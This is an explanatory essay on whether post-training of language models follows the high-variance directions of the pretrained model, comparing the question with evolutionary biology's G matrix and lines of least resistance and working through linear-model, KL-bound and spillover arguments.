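# Does post-training follow the high-variance directions of a pretrained model?

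## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant, a coding agent or some other product. Researchers disagree about how freely post-training can change what the model learned in pretraining. It may move the model mainly along directions that already had high variance after pretraining.

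The idea has a precedent in evolutionary biology. Animals in a population vary more in some combinations of traits than in others. In *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, Schluter (1996) called the combination with the most genetic variance the "genetic line of least resistance" and found that related vertebrate species had tended to diverge close to it. If post-training behaves similarly, we could use measurements of a base model (a model after pretraining and before any further training) to partly predict how training will change it, including side effects.

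### A base model learns to be polite

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a model responds to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" before and after post-training. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text that resembled a web page, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that model, answered in two sentences.

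Politeness makes a better test case than stopping. Lambert also prints two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is brusque advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and the other starts with sympathy. A base model can write either, because its training text includes both brusque and kind people. Suppose somebody records the network's internal state while it writes a few thousand replies of both sorts, and the difference between brusque and kind is among the largest in the record. The question is whether training the model to be polite moves its internal state along that existing direction or builds a new one that the base model hardly used. The answer matters most when the existing direction mixes politeness with other traits. If kind people in the pretraining text are also wordy and quick to agree, a model that moves along that direction will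 become wordy and agreeable as well, even if the developer only wanted it to be polite.

Many practitioners hold a looser form of the idea, which Lambert calls the elicitation theory. Under this theory, post-training draws out and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already contains. He expects it to hold only for light post-training. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining, and developers have since raised the share. The geometric hypothesis is stricter than the elicitation theory, which would still hold if post-training brought out an ability that the base model held along a direction with very little variance.

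### The methods of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), but trains the model on prompts paired with answers it should reproduce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers,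 for instance by comparing them with the known solution of a mathematics problem.

The reinforcement learning methods commonly maximise the average of

R(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer, R the reward, and the KL term a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers, π, has departed from that of a fixed reference model. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and some variants drop it to zero. Ordinary SFT has no such term, and its answers usually come from outside the model. There is reason from the outset, then, to expect the methods to leave different traces in the same network.

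### Weights, activations and a cloud of points

In its simplest form, a layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, called a weight matrix, and passes on a new list, y = Wx. Training sets the entries of W, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The lists are called activations, and they change with the input. Subtracting the pretrained weight matrix from the post-trained one gives the weight update, ΔW. Running the same text through both models and subtracting the activations gives the activation shift.

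If we record two coordinates of an activation for a thousand inputs and plot each input as a point, coordinates that rise and fall together produce a tilted ellipse. The covariance matrix of this cloud of points has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and their covariance off it. An eigenvector of the matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and the scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. If both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, one eigenvector points along (1, 1), with a variance of 9, and the other along (1, −1), with a variance of 1. The long axis of the ellipse therefore holds nine tenths of the total variance and is the high-variance direction of this cloud. Principal component analysis finds such axes, whether the data has two dimensions or thousands.

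Two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates once each direction is scaled to length one. The horizontal direction (1, 0) lies 45 degrees from the long axis, with a cosine of 0.71, and the variance along it is 5 out of 10. Angle and share of variance both measure overlap, and both need to be compared with the value expected by chance. For five traits, Schluter took about 68 degrees as the angle expected between random directions. In 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically lie within a degree or so of perpendicular, so even a cosine of 0.1 is about seven times the typical chance value. Random directions are also a lenient comparison for activations, because the differences between a base model's activations already lean toward the long axis of their cloud before any post-training.

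A high cosine can also mislead, by hiding a sizable change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after SFT on four tasks and found cosines above 0.96 throughout. But two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 differ by a vector more than a quarter as long as either, and the cosine doesn't determine that vector's direction. When the same study represented the activations with a large dictionary of sparse features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

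Singular value decomposition finds the principal directions of a weight matrix. It splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, so that a circle of inputs becomes an ellipse of outputs. The stretch factors are the singular values, and the corresponding input and output axes are the singular vectors. A principal direction of a weight matrix is a singular vector with a large singular value, which means the layer amplifies that direction strongly. The same decomposition, applied to a centred table of recorded activations, gives the activations' high-variance directions. The two kinds of direction are easy to confuse, but a direction that a layer amplifies strongly need not be one along which activations vary a lot.

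### Genetic variance in two traits

The two traits in this example are body mass and the length of the tibia, or shin bone. Mice in a colony differ in both, partly because of food and other surroundings. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variance that comes from the summed effects of the gene variants each animal carries, and it makes offspring resemble their parents in a predictable way. Biologists estimate it from relatives; Schluter, for example, doubled the covariance between offspring and the average of their two parents. Across two traits, the same procedure gives a genetic covariance, which measures whether heavier parents tend to have offspring with longer tibias. *How much can the orientation of G's eigenvectors tell us* explains that such covariance arises where one gene affects several traits or where genes sit close enough together to be inherited as a block.

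The G matrix contains these quantities, with additive genetic variances on its diagonal and covariances off it, and gmax is its leading eigenvector. Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, estimated the genetic correlation between mass and tibia length at 0.40 in one line of mice and 0.48 in another. If both traits are scaled to a genetic variance of 1, the lower estimate gives eigenvalues of 1.4 and 0.6. In that case gmax points toward heavier animals with longer tibias and accounts for 70 per cent of the genetic variance.

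Biologists write the expected change over one generation as Δz = Gβ, where Δz is the change in the trait means and β is the selection gradient, the direction in trait space in which fitness rises fastest. With mass as the first trait and tibia length as the second, selection on tibia length alone, β = (0, 1), gives a response of (0.4, 1), so the animals get heavier even though mass doesn't affect their fitness. Keeping mass constant requires selection for lower mass. With β = (−0.4, 1) the response is (0, 0.84), so the tibia lengthens less than before. Marchini and colleagues bred mice for longer tibiae at constant mass, and the gradients they measured had this pattern, negative for mass and positive for tibia length. The mice did evolve longer tibiae, although the genetic correlation slowed the change. In the example of the polite assistant, wordiness would correspond to body mass.

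### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that post-training follows the directions that pretraining made large can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weight version of the hypothesis is that weight updates lie in the principal directions of the pretrained weight matrices. Testing it requires only the weights before and after post-training. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far training rotates the leading singular vectors and where in the matrix the changed entries sit. For the second measurement, they used "principal weights", the entries that are largest in magnitude when the matrix is rebuilt from only its leading singular vectors. They report that reinforcement learning updates tend to fall outside these entries while SFT updates concentrate on them, so whether the weight version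 holds may depend on the training method.

The activation version of the hypothesis is that post-training shifts activations along the high-variance directions of the base model's activations. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) claims that, in networks that read brain recordings, fine-tuning concentrates on whichever direction already has the most variance, whether or not that direction suits the task. Any such claim has to specify a set of inputs, because the same base model will produce a different distribution of activations on computer code than on letters of condolence.

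A base model can continue text by many kinds of character. Under the behaviour version of the hypothesis, post-training changes conduct along the main axes on which those characters already differ. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such axes in *The Assistant Axis*. They had models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. A judge model marked each answer as full, partial or no role-play, and the researchers averaged the activations over the full and partial answers separately, so one role could yield two vectors. They then ran a principal component analysis on each model's 377 to 463 role vectors, and they call the space spanned by the resulting components persona space. In Gemma 2 27B, the only model for which they compared the base and post-trained versions, the two sets of components were nearly identical. However, the base model was reading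 answers that the post-trained model had written, so the comparison shows how the base model represents those characters but not which characters it would produce by itself.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* makes a related but weaker claim, that post-training refines an assistant character "roughly within the space of existing personas". A model could move along the tenth component of persona space and fit this claim, because it stays within the space, while contradicting the behaviour version, which requires it to follow the highest-variance directions.

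### Why one version can hold while another fails

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. Its principal direction is the first coordinate, which it amplifies more. If the inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 6 respectively, the outputs have standard deviations of 3 and 6, so their high-variance direction is the second coordinate. If training adds 0.5 to the second multiplier, the weight update has no component along the principal direction, but the activations shift along the high-variance direction, with a typical size of 3. Only the activation version of the hypothesis holds in this case. If training adds 0.5 to the first multiplier instead, only the weight version holds, and the typical activation shift is 0.5.

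*CARE* (2026), a paper on compressing attention layers, gives the general rule. With activations as rows, a weight change ΔW has an average squared effect of ‖√C · ΔW‖² on a layer's output, where C is the uncentred covariance matrix of the layer's inputs and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A small weight change in a direction where inputs are typically large can therefore affect the output more than a large change in a direction where they are typically small. In a deep network, training also shifts each layer's inputs by changing the layers below.

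In real networks, the directions with large singular values match the high-variance activation directions more closely than in the toy example. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance during the pretraining of Pythia, a family of openly released models. The two sets of vectors did not overlap at the start, but after 1,000 training steps the directions with large singular values had begun to line up with the activation covariance in every weight matrix. Directions with small singular values also overlap with it more than expected by chance, so an update confined to them can still reach important parts of the activation space.

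Differences in behaviour also don't always match differences in activations. On 18,777 assistant responses from a chat dataset, Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space explained between 19.4 and 33.6 per cent of the activation variance, depending on the model. They attribute the rest to the content and syntax of the responses. Training could therefore turn a ghost into a consultant, a large move in persona space, without changing activations along the directions where they vary most. Training can also add behaviour that no character had. *The persona selection model*, the longer post on the same theory, points out that no persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling external tools. A model that learns this syntax has gained something outside the old differences between characters, regardless of the directions in which its activations moved.

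### Biological quantities and their counterparts

| In biology | Candidate in a language model | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Population | One model run on many inputs, or playing many characters | All the "members" share the same weights |
| Trait | A coordinate of an activation, or a score for some behaviour | The researcher picks the coordinates, and rescaling them can change which direction leads |
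| Additive genetic variance | Variance of activations over inputs, or of role vectors over characters | There are no parents and offspring from which to estimate inheritance |
| G matrix | Covariance matrix of activations or of role vectors | It changes with the inputs or roles in the sample |
| gmax | Leading high-variance direction, or first component of persona space | The leading singular vector of a weight matrix is a rival candidate, but it measures amplification |
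| Selection gradient | Direction in which reward rises, or loss falls, fastest | Training computes this gradient for weights, while a selection gradient refers to traits |
| Change in gene frequencies | Weight update | Selection re-sorts existing variants, while training can write entirely new values |
| Change in trait means | Activation shift, or change in behaviour | Both depend on the test inputs |
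| Divergence between species | Difference between models post-trained from one base | Such models often share data and methods |

The first entry is the weakest. A population contains many individuals with different genomes, and selection occurs when some leave more offspring than others. A base model is a single individual whose "variance" comes from feeding it different inputs or asking it to play different characters, and gradient descent can change a weight without any variation among characters. Models pretrained separately from different random starting points would be more like a population, but their internal coordinates do not correspond, and a developer normally post-trains only one.

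*The persona selection model* offers the nearest substitute. In its account, pretraining produces a probability distribution over characters, and each post-training example raises the weight of characters likely to have given the desired answer and lowers the weight of the rest. If the characters' traits follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix C, and training multiplies the weight of a character with traits z by the exponential of β · z, the mean of the distribution moves by exactly Cβ, which is the biologists' equation with C in place of G. Real post-training may not reweight characters in this way. *The persona selection model* leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains, and Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less persona-like.

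Biologists have also measured variance inside single organisms. *Developmental lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* (Rohner, 2025) compared the left and right forelegs of dung beetles. Both legs share one genome and one environment, so their differences reflect accidents of development. The covariance matrix of those differences predicted the genetic covariance between beetle families well, but not how populations at different latitudes had diverged.

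## What theory predicts about the direction of change

Under simple conditions, populations and neural networks both change fastest along their high-variance directions, though for different reasons. In both, this bias weakens as change continues. In neural networks, it can also disappear or reverse when training limits how far the model's outputs can move, as reinforcement learning usually does.

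### Lande's equation

The geneticist Russell Lande published the equation Δz = Gβ in 1979. Its derivation starts from an animal's relative fitness, w, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average. Weighting each parent by w shifts the trait means by the covariance between w and the traits. Biologists call this shift the selection differential, s.

The slopes from a linear regression of w on the traits make up the selection gradient β. It follows that s equals Pβ, where P is the covariance matrix of the measured traits, including environmental variation. When the selected parents exceed the population mean by s, their offspring inherit only the additive genetic part of that difference, which averages GP⁻¹s. Substituting Pβ for s gives Gβ. With a single trait, a measured variance of 2, a genetic variance of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, the selected parents exceed the mean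 by 1 and their offspring exceed it by 0.5.

The derivation assumes that the traits and their genetic part are normally distributed, and that no single gene supplies most of the variance. Arnold, Pfrender and Jones (2001) point out in *The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution* that extrapolating beyond one generation also requires G and P to stay constant.

A more general derivation needs fewer assumptions but predicts less. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an identity that splits any change in an average into two parts, one from changing frequencies and one from changing values. The frequency part always equals a covariance matrix times a set of regression slopes. Because this is true by definition, Frank calls the result "simply a notational partition of change". The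 biological prediction also requires that a G matrix measured beforehand still applies while selection acts.

### Two traits and one optimum

Suppose that two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.8 between them:

G = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

Then gmax points along (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8, and the minor axis points along (1, −1), with a variance of 0.2. Suppose selection favours larger values of trait 1 and does not act on trait 2, so that β = (1, 0). The response is (1, 0.8). Selection is 45 degrees away from gmax, but the response is only about 6 degrees away, because β has equal components along the two axes and G multiplies one by 1.8 and the other by 0.2. Selection along the minor axis would produce a response in the same direction, but the population would move at a ninth of the speed that equally strong selection would produce along gmax.

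Selection usually weakens as a population approaches its fitness optimum. Suppose the optimum is one unit above the current mean for trait 1 and at the current mean for trait 2. If log fitness falls by half the squared distance from the optimum, the peak has a curvature of 1 in every direction, and the selection gradient equals the gap between the mean and the optimum. The gap then shrinks as exp(−1.8t) along gmax and as exp(−0.2t) along the minor axis.

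| Time | Gap closed along gmax | Gap closed along minor axis | Trait means | Angle between total change and gmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0% | 0% | (0, 0) | 6° |
| 1 | 83% | 18% | (0.51, 0.33) | 12° |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 63% | (0.82, 0.18) | 32° |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% | (0.93, 0.07) | 41° |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | (1, 0) | 45° |

The path curves because trait 2 starts at its optimum, rises to about 0.34 through its genetic correlation with trait 1, and then returns to the optimum. Arnold and colleagues note that the path is straight only if selection points along one of the axes of G. By the end, the bias towards gmax has disappeared, and the direction of the total change depends only on where the optimum was.

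The bias lasts longer when the smaller variance is lower. An axis closes 63 per cent of its gap in a time equal to 1 divided by its variance. For the minor axis, that time is 5 units here, but it would be 500 if the variance were 0.002. Biologists disagree about whether the bias is typically brief or long-lasting. In a 1988 model, Zeng assumed that genetic constraints matter only in the short term. Chenoweth, Rundle and Blows (2010), in *The Contribution of Selection and Genetic Constraints to Phenotypic Divergence*, counter that some trait combinations may have very little genetic variance, and that selection can deplete it further.

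Depletion also weakens the bias, because selection removes more variance in directions that have more of it. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) derive formulas in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* for a population in which nothing replenishes the variance. In the example above, these formulas predict that the population closes 64 per cent of the gap along gmax after one time unit and 17 per cent along the minor axis. By then the variance along gmax has fallen from 1.8 to 0.64 and the variance along the minor axis has hardly changed, so the ratio has dropped from nine to less than four.

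### The same rates in a linear model

A linear model predicts a number as w · x, where x is a list of inputs with mean zero and w now stands for a list of weights. If the correct weights are w*, half the average squared error is ½dᵀCd, where d = w* − w is the remaining gap in the weights and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction Cd. If C has the same entries as the G matrix above, then after one time unit the gap shrinks by 83 per cent along the major axis and 18 per cent along the minor axis, as it did for the trait means.

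In the linear model, however, the covariance acts through the loss. The weights can move equally easily in both directions, but an error along the minor axis barely affects the predictions, so the gradient there is small. In the population, an error of a given size reduced fitness equally along either axis, and change along the minor axis was slow because there was little variation along it. From the same starting gap, gradient descent removes 91 per cent of the loss after one time unit, while the population makes up only 65 per cent of its shortfall in log fitness. A developer therefore gives up little by stopping training before the weights have finished changing in the low-variance directions.

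Another difference is that G describes the population before selection starts, whereas C describes the inputs in the current training run. In post-training, those inputs are the pretrained lower layers' representations of the post-training prompts and answers. Gradient descent should therefore change the weights slowly along any direction in which these inputs hardly vary, even if that direction had high variance during pretraining.

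Frank writes the main part of any update, in evolution or in training, as Mf, where f is a force such as a gradient and M is a matrix that rescales it. For natural selection M is the covariance matrix of the traits, for plain gradient descent it is the identity matrix, and for the optimiser Adam it is a diagonal matrix estimated from past gradients. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent exactly simulates the evolution of an asexual population if a particular kind of random noise is added. The same is true of Adam if its momentum term is also changed. But the proof relies on the researcher being free to choose how to divide the total population into smaller ones, and this choice sets the variance that acts as M. So we can't use the equivalence to predict which directions an ordinary training run will favour.

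Depth also makes a network learn faster in directions that it already transmits strongly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed how learning in deep networks without nonlinear units can split into separate modes. It assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction, so the effect doesn't come from input covariance. If a mode passes through two layers with strengths a and b, its overall strength, ab, changes at a rate of (a² + b²) times the remaining error. The factor is 2 if both strengths are 1, and 0.02 if both are 0.1. A connection that pretraining made strong can therefore learn a hundred times faster than a weak one with the same error. This is the clearest theoretical support for the weight version of the hypothesis, though it assumes that the new task uses the same modes as the old one.

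### The weight update of one layer

In a real network, a layer that computes y = Wx receives an error signal δ for every training example, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradient with respect to W is the product δxᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of η therefore produces the weight update

ΔW = −η Σ δxᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the examples in all the training steps. Each row of ΔW is a weighted sum of the input activations. If no training input had a component along some direction, the update has none there either.

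If the error signals are unrelated to the inputs and to one another, the expected squared size of the update along an input direction is proportional to the average squared activation along that direction. With the example matrix as the input covariance, the major axis accounts for nine tenths of the update's expected squared size. Later inputs also have nine times as much variance along the major axis as along the minor one, so the ratio between the axes' contributions to the squared change in the layer's output is 81 to 1. The major axis therefore accounts for about 99 per cent of that change.

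In practice, error signals depend on the inputs, which can override the preference for high-variance directions. If the error is proportional to an input's component along the minor axis, the update lies entirely along that axis, though it is smaller than it would be otherwise. Adam further weakens the link between updates and activations because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the rows of the update may no longer be sums of activations.

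The result concerns only the input side of the update. On a new input x′, the update shifts the layer's output by −η Σ δ(x · x′), a weighted sum of error signals. The size of the shift depends on how closely x′ resembles the training inputs, but its direction comes from the error signals. The activation version of the hypothesis therefore also requires that the error signals tend to point along the high-variance directions of the output. The weight version requires that the high-variance directions of the activations line up with the singular vectors of W, because the result is only about the activations. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that the two partly line up during pretraining, which gives the weight version some indirect support.

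### When a limit on outputs makes high variance costly

The argument is different if training penalises changes in the model's output. Suppose the linear model outputs a normal distribution with mean w · x and variance 1. Changing the weights by Δ then produces an average KL divergence of ½ΔᵀCΔ between the old and new output distributions. A step of length 1 produces a divergence of 0.9 along the major axis and 0.1 along the minor axis, so the weights can move three times as far along the minor axis for the same divergence.

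Natural gradient descent takes the direction that improves the objective most for a given small KL divergence. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the output distribution changes as the parameters change. In the linear model this matrix is C. The ordinary gradient step was Cd, so the natural step is C⁻¹Cd = d, which points straight towards the correct weights. After one time unit, 63 per cent of the gap has closed along both axes, so learning is no longer faster along the high-variance axis.

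The prediction reverses for a natural-gradient step if the gradient doesn't already favour the high-variance direction. Suppose a reward rises fastest along (1, 0), which has equal components along the high-variance and low-variance directions. The natural-gradient step is then proportional to C⁻¹(1, 0), or (1, −0.8), which lies about 84 degrees from the high-variance direction. Selection with the same gradient gave (1, 0.8).

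This is consistent with Otwinowski and LaMont's result that selection is itself a natural-gradient process, because the two KL divergences compare different distributions. For a population, the divergence compares the spread of traits before and after selection, and shifting the mean by Δ gives a divergence of ½ΔᵀG⁻¹Δ. A one-unit shift gives 0.28 along gmax, where the old and new populations still overlap heavily, and 2.5 along the minor axis. For a model, the divergence compares outputs on each input, and a weight change of a given size alters the outputs more along a high-variance direction. The covariance matrix is inverted in the population's formula but not in the model's, so higher variance lowers the divergence for a population and raises it for a model, and a KL limit therefore restricts the model more in high-variance directions.

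Researchers usually study natural gradients because they speed up progress along directions that ordinary gradient descent neglects. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that natural gradient descent converges at a faster rate than ordinary gradient descent in two-layer networks, without generalising worse. Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin (2018) derived the exact natural gradient for deep linear networks in *Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks*. According to a review on the NIPS conference site, it removes the uneven curvature that depth introduces, so the network learns as though it were shallow. Strong modes would then lose their advantage too.

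However, developers rarely use natural gradients for language models, and a KL penalty alone doesn't have the same effect. At the start of training the model equals the reference model, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the first step follows the ordinary reward gradient. In the linear model, if the reward gradient contains a factor of C, as gradients that reach the weights through the inputs generally do, the early bias towards the major axis remains despite the penalty. After one time unit, plain gradient descent with a penalty of strength 1 covers 83 per cent of the distance to its final point along the major axis and 18 per cent along the minor axis. In theory, reinforcement learning can therefore avoid high-variance directions, but whether it does depends on the optimiser, the reward and the length of training.

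### Bounds for reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues use the KL argument to derive a chain of bounds on weight updates. They start from an ideal target that multiplies the probability of each answer under a reference policy by exp(R/λ), where R is the reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. If a small training step fits the model to this target as closely as possible, the KL divergence between the new and old models is no larger than that between the target and the old model, apart from a correction that vanishes as the step shrinks. Some algorithms have no KL penalty and instead ignore changes that would move the ratio of new to old probabilities more than ε from 1. For these algorithms, the bound on the divergence is of order ε² when steps are small.

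Limiting how much a model's outputs change also limits how much its weights change, if the outputs are sensitive enough to the weights. If the KL divergence in one step is at most K, and the Fisher information is at least μ in every direction the step might take, then the parameters move by at most about √(2K/μ). The same reasoning applies to a single weight matrix W, using its share of the KL limit, δ_W, and its own minimum Fisher information, μ_W.

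A theorem by Wedin (1972) converts the limit on size into a limit on rotation. For the subspace that the k leading singular vectors span, the largest angle of rotation Θ satisfies

sin Θ ≤ √(2δ_W/μ_W) / γ_k,

where γ_k is the gap between the kth singular value and the next. A budget of 0.0002, a minimum curvature of 1 and a gap of 0.2 keep the rotation below 6 degrees. No singular value can change by more than the size of the update either, which is 0.02 in this case. If the minimum curvature is 0.01 instead, the right-hand side equals 1 and the theorem permits any rotation up to 90 degrees.

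That sensitivity to curvature weakens the argument, because Zhu and colleagues expect updates to favour flat directions, where the outputs change little. In those directions μ is small, so the bound is loosest there. The bounds also cover only one step at a time, and thousands of small steps in a consistent direction can add up to a large rotation.

A small rotation also doesn't show that an update avoided the principal directions, because an update that only increases the largest singular value changes the matrix entirely along its principal direction and rotates nothing. Zhu and colleagues accept that the KL limit alone doesn't determine where an update will land, so they also rely on the uneven curvature of a pretrained network. They did not measure that curvature because doing so takes too much compute for models that write long chains of reasoning. They used principal weights as a stand-in,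 citing experiments in which changes to those weights sharply reduced reasoning performance. The theorems alone do not imply the prediction, but the measurements on checkpoints fit it, as does an experiment in which they rotated some layers' weights.

### Two null models

The simplest baseline for overlap is a random direction. Its mean angle to any fixed axis is about 67 degrees in five dimensions and about 89 degrees in 4,096, a typical width for a language model's activations. On average, a random direction has d/n of its squared length in a given d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space, so ten axes out of 4,096 would hold about 0.24%. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this rule as a null model for fine-tuning and argue that real updates have far too much structure to fit it.

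Biologists have a stricter null model in genetic drift, the random change in trait means that results when a finite number of parents happen to leave the next generation. Since the parents are a sample from the population, their average varies most where the population does. After t generations, the covariance matrix of the means of many separate populations is

(t/Nₑ)G,

where Nₑ is the effective population size. After 100 generations with an effective size of 1,000, the populations in the example would have a variance of 0.18 along gmax and 0.02 along the minor axis. The typical population would have drifted in a direction about 18 degrees from gmax, without any selection. For random directions in two dimensions, the corresponding angle is 45 degrees.

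Selection that varies at random produces an even stronger pattern. If the selection gradients have covariance matrix B and fluctuate independently between generations, the covariance among populations after t generations is tGBG. When selection varies equally in all directions, the variances along the two axes have a ratio of 81 to 1, and the typical angle between divergence and gmax is 6 degrees. Overlap between divergence and gmax therefore can't establish that selection occurred, or that genetic constraint diverted the response to it. Chenoweth and colleagues propose measuring selection separately in each population, then checking whether B alone or GBG better matches the observed divergence.

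Another complication is that G may have come to resemble the fitness landscape. In Otwinowski and LaMont's equations, selection removes variance fastest across a fitness ridge and slowest along it, until the population varies most along the ridge. If optima also move along ridges, as in one of the models Arnold and colleagues review, species will diverge along gmax even if G never constrained their evolution.

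The closest counterpart of drift in a layer of a language model is an update made from random error signals. In the example, nine tenths of such an update's squared size lies on the major axis. An experimenter could estimate this baseline by training on shuffled answers or random rewards. If a weight update overlaps with high-variance input activations more than a random direction does, but no more than this baseline, the overlap provides little information about the task. However, the baseline depends on how one models the noise. In Grimmer's scheme, drift is equal in all directions as long as the variance of the tracked population stays constant.

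### Side effects of small and well-aimed updates

Training on a few examples can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this spillover and prove a lower bound on it in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. In the linear model, suppose that fine-tuning must raise the output by 1 on a single input of length 1. Gradient descent changes the weights only along that input, so the smallest sufficient change is the input vector itself. If the input lies on the major axis, the average squared change in output over the population of inputs is 1.8. If it lies on the minor axis, the average is 0.2, so some spillover still occurs.

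In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian takes the place of the input. It records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly, and its rows for the fine-tuning examples span what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. They take the direction within this space in which a parameter change of length 1 affects the other outputs least, and write γ² for the average squared effect there. Spillover is then at least a constant times

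(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²,

where ‖r₀‖ is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples and σ is the largest singular value of their Jacobian. To correct the error, the parameters must move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ, and wherever they go within the tangent space, the other outputs change by at least γ for each unit of movement.

Keeping the parameters close to their starting point doesn't help, because the bound already assumes they move only a little. It assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent that fits the examples, and a Jacobian that hardly changes during training. The bound becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, since a larger tangent space is more likely to contain a harmless direction. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple nonlinear models, where spillover tracked the overlap between tangent spaces and not the distance between inputs. They offer the bound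 as a plausible explanation for side effects in language models.

Spillover isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis, because the bound requires only that γ be greater than zero, not that the update follow the leading direction. An algorithm that can leave the tangent space can also avoid some of the spillover. In the linear example, if the fine-tuning input is (1, 0), gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0) and produces an average squared change of 1. The weight change (1, −0.8) has the same effect on that input but reduces the average squared change to 0.36. Of the weight changes that achieve the edit, this one gives the lowest KL divergence, which in this model is half the average squared change.

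Avoiding a sensitive direction at the start may not be enough either. Springer and colleagues consider a model whose safe behaviour depends on a few directions in weight space with high Fisher information. Even if the fine-tuning gradient is initially perpendicular to all of these directions, it changes as the weights move, and it begins to point towards them if the loss surface curves in the right way.

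Training can damage safe behaviour even when the first step leaves it unchanged. One example is the loss −a − ab, where both parameters start at zero and safe behaviour depends on b. The first step changes only a, but the slope along b is −a, so b starts to grow as soon as a does. Early in training, b is about t²/2, where t is training time. If the damage to safety is proportional to b², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time makes the drift in b four times as large and the damage sixteen times as large. The general theorem has the same exponents and holds early in training for a model that starts at an optimum for the safe behaviour. It also requires the curvature to couple the task to the sensitive directions. In the example, the ab term provides this coupling, and b would never move without it.

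Springer and colleagues confirmed on two small language models that the estimated Fisher information is concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and scored each total weight change by its overlap with those directions. When they trained all the weights, most of the datasets that damaged safety scored higher than the harmless ones. The score separated the two groups less clearly with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They could not measure the curvature coupling itself because it required too much computation, so it remains unknown whether the damage came from trajectories that bent during training or from an overlap present from the first step.

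## Comparisons of diverged populations and species

If the theory is right, populations that separated recently should differ mainly along gmax, and species that separated longer ago should do so less. Biologists test this by measuring genetic variance in one living population and then checking the direction in which its relatives have diverged. In most published cases, that direction is closer to gmax than expected by chance, often much closer. However, differences in body size account for part of this agreement. In Australian rainbow fish, researchers could separate a known adaptation from all other change, and the direction of the adaptation was well away from gmax.

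### Sticklebacks and four other groups

Marine sticklebacks colonised the lakes and rivers of coastal British Columbia at the end of the last ice age and have since evolved into many freshwater forms. Schluter randomly crossed wild adults of the open-water form from Enos Lake, on Vancouver Island, and raised the young of 67 families in aquariums. He measured body length, body depth, mouth width, and the number and length of the gill rakers, comb-like projections that keep food from escaping through the gills.

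In these fish, gmax accounted for 71 per cent of the genetic variance. It ran from short, slender fish with narrow mouths and many long rakers to long, deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few, short rakers. The main axis of difference among the region's stickleback populations was 18 degrees from gmax, compared with 68 degrees expected by chance. When Schluter resampled his families a thousand times, he couldn't distinguish the 18 degrees from zero.

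He then collected published genetic measurements for a Galápagos finch, the song sparrow, the collared flycatcher and deer mice, and compared each with its relatives. That gave 23 comparisons, ten among finches and nine among sparrows. The average angle between gmax and the direction of divergence was 35 degrees, with a standard error of about 7 degrees.

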